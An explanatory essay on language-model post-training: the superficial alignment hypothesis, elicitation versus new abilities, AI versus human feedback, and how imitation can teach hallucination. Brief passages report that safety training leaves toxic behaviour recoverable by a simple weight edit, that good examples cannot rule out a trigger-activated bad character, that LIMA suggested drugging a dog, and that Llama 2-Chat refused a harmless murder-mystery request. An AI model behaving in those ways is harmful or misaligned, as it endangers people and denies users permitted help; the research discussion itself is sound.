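LIMA stands for "less is more for alignment". The team, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the answers to the other 200 prompts themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer. They accepted a Stack Exchange answer, for example, only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and did not use the first person.

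Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They could pick either answer or report that neither was significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, the RLHF-trained OpenAI model that the Stanford group also used for comparison. The figure was 58% against Google's chatbot Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

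Some of the smaller experiments are better evidence for the hypothesis than these headline figures. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in six of ten test chats the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so it probably had most of that ability already.

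The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers. Using sixteen times as much data did not raise the scores that ChatGPT gave the model's answers, while filtering the training data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. The Stanford group's models also did no better with 52,000 demonstrations than with 10,000.

### What "equal or preferred" leaves out

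The phrase "equal or preferred" counts every tie in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI*, a critical 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the shares of wins and losses separately, so the share of ties can be found by subtraction.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Opponent preferred | LIMA equal or preferred | Opponent equal or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 47% |
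| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 82% |

By the same generous measure, GPT-4 was equal or preferred in 82% of cases. Raters preferred Bard to LIMA more often than the reverse, since LIMA's 58% against Bard includes ties. LIMA beat DaVinci003 by roughly 132 prompts to 105, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the two were equally good, so the lead is only suggestive.

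LIMA and DaVinci003 were built on different base models, so even a decisive win for LIMA would not have isolated the effect of RLHF. The only other model tested that shared LIMA's base model was Alpaca 65B, which Meta's team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, also without RLHF. The experiment therefore compares carefully chosen demonstrations with a larger, less carefully chosen set. It does not compare the same model with and without human feedback. The Stanford group did make that comparison, on a much smaller model.

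The LessWrong post also criticised Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks and for testing the wrong thing. Its author, like Habryka, saw RLHF mainly as a way to make harmful, false or abusive replies rarer. LIMA's training set contained 13 examples about safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug. The other models answered the same 30 prompts as part of the main comparison, but the researchers did not report how safe those answers were, so LIMA's 80% cannot be compared with theirs. Zhou and colleagues conceded that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product.

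Some readers thought the post went too far. One commenter pointed out that common benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, which alignment training hardly changes, so they would have revealed little about its effects. Another thought that human judgment was better than most benchmarks and that GPT-4 was an unusually hard opponent. The post's author had also argued that a few good examples can't rule out harmful behaviour, since they are also consistent with a character who behaves well until some trigger appears. A commenter replied that ruling out such behaviour was not part of the hypothesis. The author answered that he was disputing the prediction that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, and conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently". LIMA confirms the prediction if 80% safe replies are sufficient, but is evidence against it if the standard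 is GPT-4.

### Where tuned and base models differ

A win rate can't show what fine-tuning changed inside an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to find out token by token:

1. A tuned model answers a prompt, always taking its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the same prompt and the same answer up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
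3. The researchers look up where the tuned model's token stands in the base model's ranking.

They did this for 1,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The tuned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The researchers called tokens outside the top three "shifted". In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, between 5% and 8% of tokens were shifted. Only one of the tuned models, Llama 2-Chat, had been through RLHF. The other two had only supervised fine-tuning, yet they shifted about as many tokens and often the same ones.

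Most shifted tokens expressed style or caution, such as "However", "cannot", "sorry", "Remember", or the number that opens a list. Names, facts and figures mostly appeared at positions where the two models agreed. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

This is more direct evidence than LIMA's, but it shows only that tuning changes few tokens, and those few can change an answer substantially. A reply to a dangerous request that begins "Sure" goes on very differently from one that begins "sorry", and in arithmetic a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. At these rates, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, including about 16 outside its top three. The base model also receives the tuned model's text at every step, so each comparison starts from an opening that the base model might never have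 produced alone.

### How far a prompt can go

If a base model mainly lacks a good opening, a prompt might supply one. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL, that describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three example questions with polished answers. The user's question follows, and the base model continues the text with no change to its weights. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 other prompts for safety.

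| Base model | Average with a plain template | Average with URIAL | Average of the developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (with RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with RLHF) |

The style of the examples mattered more than their relevance. When the researchers searched 800,000 stored examples for those closest to each question, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.72. The 70B model scored 4.62 with a single polished example. Tuning also caused some problems that prompting avoided. Mistral's tuned model denied that Facebook had changed its name, while the prompted base model gave the new name. Llama 2-Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

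A lead of 0.07 points on GPT-4's scale is too small to show that prompting beats RLHF. Lin and colleagues also modelled their examples on the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people found more appealing, and supposed that ChatGPT's tendency to make lists came from its reward model. URIAL therefore uses a style that earlier feedback training had already produced. The result shows that a base model can easily adopt that style once somebody has written it down, but not that anyone could have found the style without feedback. The researchers also thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training.

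### Tasks where more examples keep helping

LIMA and URIAL both relied on open-ended questions, for which style counts heavily. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks that a standard test can mark. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples in school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

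P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under such a law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy by 15% of its current value, and ten times the data would raise it by 58%. The law must break down eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100%. But the hypothesis suggests that the models would level off after a few hundred examples, and they had not.

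The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes almost stopped falling after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling with more examples.

They also tested LIMA directly by training one copy of Llama 3 8B on its 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. The same judge favoured the more accurate model on multi-step questions, but the mathematics result makes any win rate doubtful as evidence of ability.

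The team also showed that fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the base model's training data ended, and trained models on them. The base model then answered 65% of direct questions and 37% of questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the year's most-streamed song. A copy previously trained on multi-step questions answered 81% and 55%, although that training included nothing about the new events.

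Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They state it slightly more strongly than Zhou and colleagues did, with knowledge coming "entirely" rather than "almost entirely" from pretraining, and a hundred news items are few compared with a pretraining corpus. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning and left RLHF to later work. But their scaling results refute the prediction that a small set of examples is enough, at least for tasks with right answers.

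They leave open where the growing ability comes from. A model trained on seven thousand mathematics problems might learn to reason from them, or it might gradually learn to use reasoning it had picked up in pretraining. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), took the second view but rejected the word "superficial". He compared a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team spends the season adjusting the aerodynamics and other parts of the car, and can gain more from this than from changing to a new chassis. His own group had raised the average test score of a small open model from 35 to 48 with almost the same pretraining.

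Lambert thought LIMA's intuition was right but that casual readers drew the wrong lesson from it. A few thousand examples can transform a model's style and its scores on chat benchmarks, but the gains often don't carry over to harder abilities. He saw stronger support for elicitation in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where training on a few thousand problems could take a model well past what millions of worked examples had achieved. He admitted that the theory's weak point is that researchers rarely know whether a skill is entirely new to a model.

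### Measuring how much a model still has to be given

By 2026 several groups were trying to replace words such as "knowledge" and "superficial" with something measurable. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, used program length. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score:

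C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program may use a model with weights θ for free

A program that solves 90% of school word problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. A program that can use a pretrained model could be much shorter. The difference in length is the information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

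No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers built many and kept the best at each length. Some programs contained a prompt, some a set of training examples, and some a small set of extra weights. A program's length included this material but not standard software libraries. The researchers compressed prompts and training text with the language model, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. Program length puts LIMA's argument from few examples and URIAL's argument from prompting on the same scale, because a few examples and a prompt are both ways to write a short program.

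Some of the programs were smaller than a kilobyte. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of about 545 bytes raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised the score of Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

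The researchers also compared models before and after their developers' own post-training. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, levelled off at 58.4% on GSM8K, and reaching that score took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and for post-trained models in general, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues infer that pretraining makes high performance reachable and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

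That account fits most of their data, but SmolLM3's top score also rose by 24 points after post-training, to a level the pretrained version did not reach with any program they tried. A better program might reach it, or post-training may have taught the model something new, possibly through GSM8K's own training problems, which were in the post-training data.

The definition reconciles LIMA with the power law, because a very short program can take a model most of the way to good performance while each further gain still requires much more information. It is also broader than the test in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted as superficial only what a change to the model's final layer could achieve, and found that mathematical reasoning needed more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that such changes gave programs that were neither short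 nor accurate, and saw no reason to limit the idea to one layer. But their definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and it requires only that many suitable tasks exist, so no single difficult task counts against it.

### What the base model can already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. We can't infer anything about ability from this if we take it literally, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so a base model could always have written the answer by luck.

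They therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, with a limited budget for sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation is training that makes behaviour within the accessible support more reliable, and creation is training that brings new behaviour into it. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A thousand samples will include a solution 63% of the time, so a method that makes the solution routine has elicited it. If a solution needs five separate steps, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the model will find it once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare for any realistic amount of sampling to help.

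This distinction does not line up with the usual one between imitation and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or from a long search. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty, as in the RLHF of 2023, mostly reweights answers that the reference model already gives. Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, and its boundary depends on the budget, so the same improvement can count as creation for someone who draws ten samples and as elicitation for someone who draws ten thousand.

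Reweighting also implies that unwanted behaviour may survive training with a lower probability. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The researchers located weights that, when active, push the model towards toxic words. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model produced toxic text much less often, but those weights had barely changed. Small adjustments elsewhere in the network kept them from becoming active. The researchers brought the toxicity back with a simple edit that made the weights easier to activate.

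This is one behaviour in one small model, trained with DPO rather than PPO, but the elicitation view predicts this kind of result. The training taught the model to avoid using an ability it still had, which may explain why users could get around the refusals of GPT-4 and other chat models.

### Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks add abilities?

The dispute is now sharpest over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) concluded that the method's gains in mathematics and code are not new abilities, though they are large enough to look like them. It used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts.

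A made-up example shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second.

| Measure | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one good answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model sometimes could. The researchers concluded that the training produced no fundamentally new reasoning patterns. They limited this claim to the methods of the time and suspected that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change the result. Pass@k with a large k also overstates the base model's ability somewhat, because hundreds of attempts give it many chances to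 reach a correct number by faulty reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training might stay within the base model's limits. The model learns from its own attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. As a result, the model learns least from the problems that most need a new approach. The paper argues for a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, to overcome this. It judges success by whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, given the same large number of attempts.

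According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), other experiments have found that such training occasionally produces correct solutions beyond the base model's practical reach. The paper argues that a model's range can shrink at some stages of training and expand at others. The April 2025 finding therefore describes a common outcome of one kind of training, not a law of reinforcement learning. It provides little evidence about systems that search for long periods, use tools or learn from the results of their own experiments.

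### The version that survives

The claim that later training teaches only style, and needs only a few examples to do it, is wrong. Reasoning errors keep falling long after format errors have stopped falling, and fine-tuning can add facts that pretraining never contained. Lambert and other defenders of the elicitation view have also abandoned this version of it.

RLHF as companies practised it in 2023, with a KL penalty and a reward model built from ordinary human preferences, mostly made a model more likely to give answers it could already give, and supplied very little information compared with pretraining. This narrower claim has held up well. The token comparisons, the success of a thousand-token prompt and GPT-4's exam results all support it. It is weaker for post-training that includes solutions from stronger models, new facts, tools or long searches, all of which were much more common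 by 2026.

Even where this view holds, elicitation can be very useful. A correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who sees one reply and can't check it. The narrower claim only partly explains the Stanford results. PPO scored almost 11 points higher than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model, but if the good answers were already in the model, careful demonstrations should have brought them out about as well as feedback did.

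## The view that judging answers teaches more than copying them

One explanation for PPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is that people can recognise a better answer than they could write. If so, comparisons contain information that even careful demonstrations lack. In his book chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well, and thinks it holds for AI judges as well as human ones. The three separate arguments for this view in 2023 concerned the weaknesses of the people who write demonstrations, the many good ways to word an answer, and the lack of bad answers to learn from.

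### Writers' mistakes and writers' limits

In the discussion section of the Llama 2 paper, Meta's researchers wrote that they had been attracted to demonstrations because a model can learn from every token of one, whereas a comparison yields only one choice between two whole answers. But even skilled annotators write unevenly, and a model trained on their work learns to reproduce the bad answers along with the good. Its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". The researchers argued that comparisons avoid both problems because people can rank answers that are better than any they could write, just as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting.

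Suppose annotators' answers are spread evenly in quality from 1 to 10. A model that copies them perfectly averages 5.5, and 30% of its answers score 3 or less. If a reliable judge picks the best of every four answers, the average rises to about 8.5 and fewer than 1% score 3 or less. But the judge can't pick an answer that scores 11, because the model never writes one. The model must occasionally write something better than any demonstration, perhaps by combining one annotator's accuracy with another's clarity, before feedback can make such answers common.

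Touvron and colleagues saw the worst answers gradually disappear as RLHF went on, at least according to their reward models. They also found that the fine-tuned model's answers often rivalled the handwritten ones, which fits the view that judging teaches more than copying. When a model already writes that well, another handwritten answer adds little, but a rater can still pick the better of two samples.

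There is some evidence that feedback makes models better than the people or models whose answers they first learned to copy. The Stanford group's PPO model beat Davinci003, whose answers it had first copied. Raters also preferred summaries from OpenAI's 2020 feedback-trained model to human-written ones, although longer answers may explain part of both results.

The cap is less strict than Meta's wording suggests. If ten annotators each make a different mistake, the most probable answer from a model trained on all ten may contain none of those mistakes. Touvron and colleagues also credited RLHF with the superior writing of language models in general, but their evidence doesn't establish this. One of the two studies they cite, by Gilardi and colleagues, compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers at labelling text, not at writing it.

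### Many right ways to say the same thing

The other two arguments come from an April essay by Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing who had long wondered why demonstrations weren't enough. He used "reinforcement learning" for any training in which something scores the model's own answers, so his arguments are about feedback in general, not PPO in particular. He discussed these two before the argument he considered most important, which was about honesty.

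Supervised fine-tuning rewards the exact wording of the demonstration. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens, and the demonstration is "At nine." The model gives that answer a probability of 5% and "It opens at 9 a.m." a probability of 40%. Training raises the probability of "At nine." Because the probabilities must add up to one, this probably lowers the probability of the other answer, which is equally good. A rater comparing the two would have no reason to prefer either.

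Goldberg called this "a very intuitive argument, but not a very convincing one". Supervised fine-tuning works well in practice, and reinforcement learning has its own difficulties.

Later theory further supports the argument, but it also suggests a remedy that needs no feedback. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that have many correct answers, where the learner sees only one of them for each training question. It proves that choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, as supervised fine-tuning does, can fail no matter how many demonstrations there are.

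Suppose that one possible standard accepts only short answers and another accepts both short and long ones. If the strict standard is the true one, every demonstration is short. The lenient standard allows that too, so a learner can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still give a long answer to a new question. Joshi and colleagues designed a learner that avoids this:

1. It starts with a list of candidate standards and gives each a weight of one.
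2. It answers each question with whatever the greatest total weight of standards accepts.
3. It then sees a correct answer, which may differ from its own, and deletes every standard that would reject it.
4. It doubles the weight of each remaining standard that would have rejected the learner's own answer.

Nobody tells this learner whether its answers are right. But every mistake doubles the weight of the true standard, and the total weight never rises above its starting value, so with a million candidate standards the learner can make at most 19 mistakes. In the example, it gives short answers because both standards accept them.

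So the trouble comes from copying the wording, and demonstrations can still be enough for a learner that works out what makes an answer correct. But the result guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, so it doesn't help with Meta's cap.

### What good examples leave out

Goldberg found the argument about negative feedback more convincing. Demonstrations show the model right answers, while feedback on its own answers can also identify wrong ones. This difference matters a lot in learning theory, because a careless or hostile demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out the cases that matter, even if every example is correct.

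Suppose a model is learning a shop's refund policy from past replies. The true rule is that customers get a refund within 30 days.

| Time since purchase | Demonstrated reply | Reply under the true rule | Reply under "always refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 12 days | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 45 days | None given | Refuse | Refund |

Both rules fit every demonstration, and a thousand more replies about recent purchases would not show which is correct. A model that learns from feedback can offer a refund 45 days after a purchase and be told that this is wrong, which rules out "always refund". If the teacher answers truthfully, as Goldberg's argument assumes, it can no longer hide this case by leaving it out of the demonstrations.

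The learner designed by Joshi and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee depends on seeing demonstrations for the kinds of question it will later face, and here nobody demonstrates a late request. A careful demonstrator could add one, but feedback has the practical advantage that nobody has to guess in advance which mistakes the model will make.

One of the Stanford group's results fits this argument. Further fine-tuning on only the preferred answer in each pair made the model worse, while PPO, using a reward model trained on both preferred and rejected answers, made it better. PPO also differed in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rejected answers.

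### AI raters in place of people

None of these arguments requires the judge to be a person. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this directly with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model makes the comparisons. They started with summaries of Reddit posts, using the posts and about 92,000 pairs of summaries that OpenAI had collected.

The AI rater was the large version of Google's PaLM 2. It received instructions modelled on those OpenAI had given its human raters, reasoned about the two summaries, and gave a probability that each was better. Because language models can rate whichever answer comes first more highly, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They then trained one small model with the AI's preferences and another with human preferences, and asked people to rank the summaries.

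| How often people preferred the model's summaries | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| To those of the supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| To those written by the Reddit users | 79% | 80% |
| To those of the other feedback-trained model | 50% | 50% |

The small differences were not statistically significant. Both models wrote longer summaries than the supervised one, but they kept a similar lead after the researchers adjusted for length. A later version of the paper added dialogue tasks judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and AI feedback again improved results at least comparably to human feedback.

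The AI rater agreed with human choices on summaries 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (73% to 77%). This comparison favors the AI because the researchers measured its agreement on pairs where the human raters were more confident. In dialogue, its agreement with people peaked at about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

A large rater might pass its greater ability on to a small model, so the small model's improvement would be weak evidence that judging is easier than writing. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a rater the same size as the model in training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time, even though a PaLM 2 of that size matched human choices only 62.7% of the time. In a test on helpful dialogue, the rater was the model from which training began, and it scored answers directly during training.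 The resulting model beat the supervised model 66% of the time. Neither test used a stronger writer or judge, so the results are good evidence that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

The idea of AI feedback came from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical and polite person would give. In a supervised stage, a helpful model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a base model on the revisions.

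In the AI-feedback stage that followed, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A separate model compared the answers using a principle drawn at random, and the probabilities it assigned to them became the label. Anthropic mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used that model for reinforcement learning.

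Crowdworkers judged the final model more harmless than the one trained only on revisions. This supports the case for judging, since similar principles guided both stages and training on comparisons still made the model more harmless after it had learned to copy revisions. The final model also beat those trained on human feedback, but that comparison wasn't quite fair. Anthropic's earlier raters had simply chosen the more harmless answer, so they rewarded replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections, which the older models hadn't been trained to do.

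AI raters also made the standard easier to change, because Anthropic could rewrite a principle instead of collecting new labels. But they could still reward the wrong things. After too much training, the model became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

In both experiments, an AI could replace people in making individual judgments, but people still decided what those judgments should be about by writing the instructions and principles. At Anthropic, people also supplied all the labels for helpfulness.

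### When the teacher can write as well as judge

AI raters also allow a cleaner test of whether judging teaches more than copying, because the same model can write demonstrations and compare answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that popular open models learned to copy GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from the much stronger GPT-4. The models' improvement might have come from the better teacher rather than the switch to feedback.

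The researchers trained copies of several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same set of user prompts. Some copies learned only from GPT-3.5's answers. Others learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. For most base models, adding GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But for every base model, copies trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. In one test, training on GPT-4's preferences after training on its answers gave no significant further gain. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both writer and judge.

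These results are consistent with Google's because the demonstrations came from different sources. Google's supervised model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, which people liked much less than the summaries from either feedback-trained model. Training on judgments helped a lot there because the judge could recognise much better summaries than the Reddit users had written. There was much less room to improve on GPT-4's demonstrations.

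Sharma and colleagues warned against applying their finding to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but for a language model comparing may take more computation, because it has to read both answers. Their experiment also used DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs, each including one answer from the teacher, so it provides less evidence about repeated feedback on a model's latest answers.

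### Human and AI raters by 2026

In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default. He estimates that a preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human, and less than a cent from an AI. For demonstrations, AI-written answers have "largely won" because they are better than what most human writers produce at scale, which has weakened Meta's original argument. For preferences, academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

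A common rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but more biased. Noise averages out across raters. If 101 independent raters each choose correctly 62.7% of the time, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. But if a judge consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, more labels only reinforce that preference in the reward model. Lambert cites studies in which AI judges were inconsistent and favoured their own writing, so the rule is only approximate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes work in which basic AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led researchers to combine it with human feedback.

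Recent work is mostly about how to divide the labelling between people and AI. Lambert points to two 2025 studies, one by Miranda and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the others to AI. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) covers new theory on when a small set of good human labels can correct a large set of biased AI ones. No study has yet established the best balance across all subjects.

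Developers have also made the judge's standards more explicit by using rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, and an AI judge checks each item. If the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and also give points for engaging language. Some rubrics subtract points for common mistakes, which provides the negative feedback that demonstrations lack. Lambert reports that rubrics have already improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

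Another recent method, on-policy distillation, combines copying and judging. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the token's score is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The student learns to imitate the teacher through feedback on its own mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, was trained with a version that uses several teachers.

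### Where judging is hard

Raters often can't tell which answer is better, though the case for judging depends on their being able to. Touvron and colleagues supposed that people differ less when they compare answers than when they write them, but did not measure this. When Meta's raters scored helpfulness, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

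The problem grows as models improve, because more comparisons are between two good answers. Meta's reward model did little better than chance on pairs where annotators saw little difference. Lambert reports that ChatGPT once offered him two answers with almost the same content. A choice between such answers may depend on something trivial, such as how an answer begins, which raters can give too much weight.

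Judging an answer may be no easier than writing one when it takes expertise to spot an error. A reader with no medical training can tell which of two explanations of a drug is clearer, but may not notice that the clearer one gives a dangerous dose. Finding that error takes much of the knowledge needed to write the correct answer. If most raters miss it, they will agree that the dangerous answer is better, and the reward model will learn to prefer it.

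AI judges can fail in the same way even on simple material. In the 2024 experiment with school mathematics problems, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the less accurate model's answers. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommended treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard. Relying on experts gives up much of the saving that made AI feedback attractive.

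## The view that honesty needs feedback on the model's own answers

Even expert demonstrators don't know which facts the model has already learned. In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, argued that a model that copies correct answers to questions it could not have answered itself learns to answer whether or not it knows. Goldberg (2023) expanded the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. His points about varied wording and negative feedback suggested that reinforcement learning was useful, but he thought this argument showed it was necessary.

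### How a true answer can teach guessing

According to The Decoder's account of the talk, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a way to use them. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". That fact appears many times in the pretraining text, so the model learns to report what it has stored. Another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model has no stored fact to report, but training still pushes it to produce a title. It can then carry the habit of producing plausible titles over to other questions. Researchers call the resulting fluent but made-up statements hallucinations.

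Goldberg limited the argument to requests that depend on the model's own knowledge, such as a question about the common causes of flu. He excluded creative writing and tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts. When a demonstration contains a fact the model lacks, he argued, the model may memorise that one fact, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, which is normally the purpose of training, and in this case learn to make things up.

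The opposite mistake is also possible. If the demonstrated answer is "I don't know" but the model could have answered the question, the model learns to withhold knowledge. Both mistakes are likely when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, because the two models have learned different facts. Schulman predicted that models trained this way, such as Stanford's Alpaca, would hallucinate more.

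Feedback avoids the problem because the model writes the answers being scored. Answers it makes up will usually be wrong and score worse than answers based on what it has learned, which will usually be right. Schulman still saw a use for demonstrations, which can show a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit an error. But he thought the model needed reinforcement learning to learn when to do these things.

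Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so the model might simply learn the name of the film, just as it could have in pretraining. Another reader replied that a model trained on the populations of some countries can learn those figures and still have none for other countries, even though it has been trained to answer that kind of question.

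Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more errors about facts it already knew, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. Stopping training early prevented most of the added errors. Both sides were therefore partly right, since fine-tuning can teach a model new facts but makes it less reliable on others.

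### When guessing pays

To reward honesty, a developer has to put a price on errors. Goldberg suggested a very high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Take +1, 0 and −3. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

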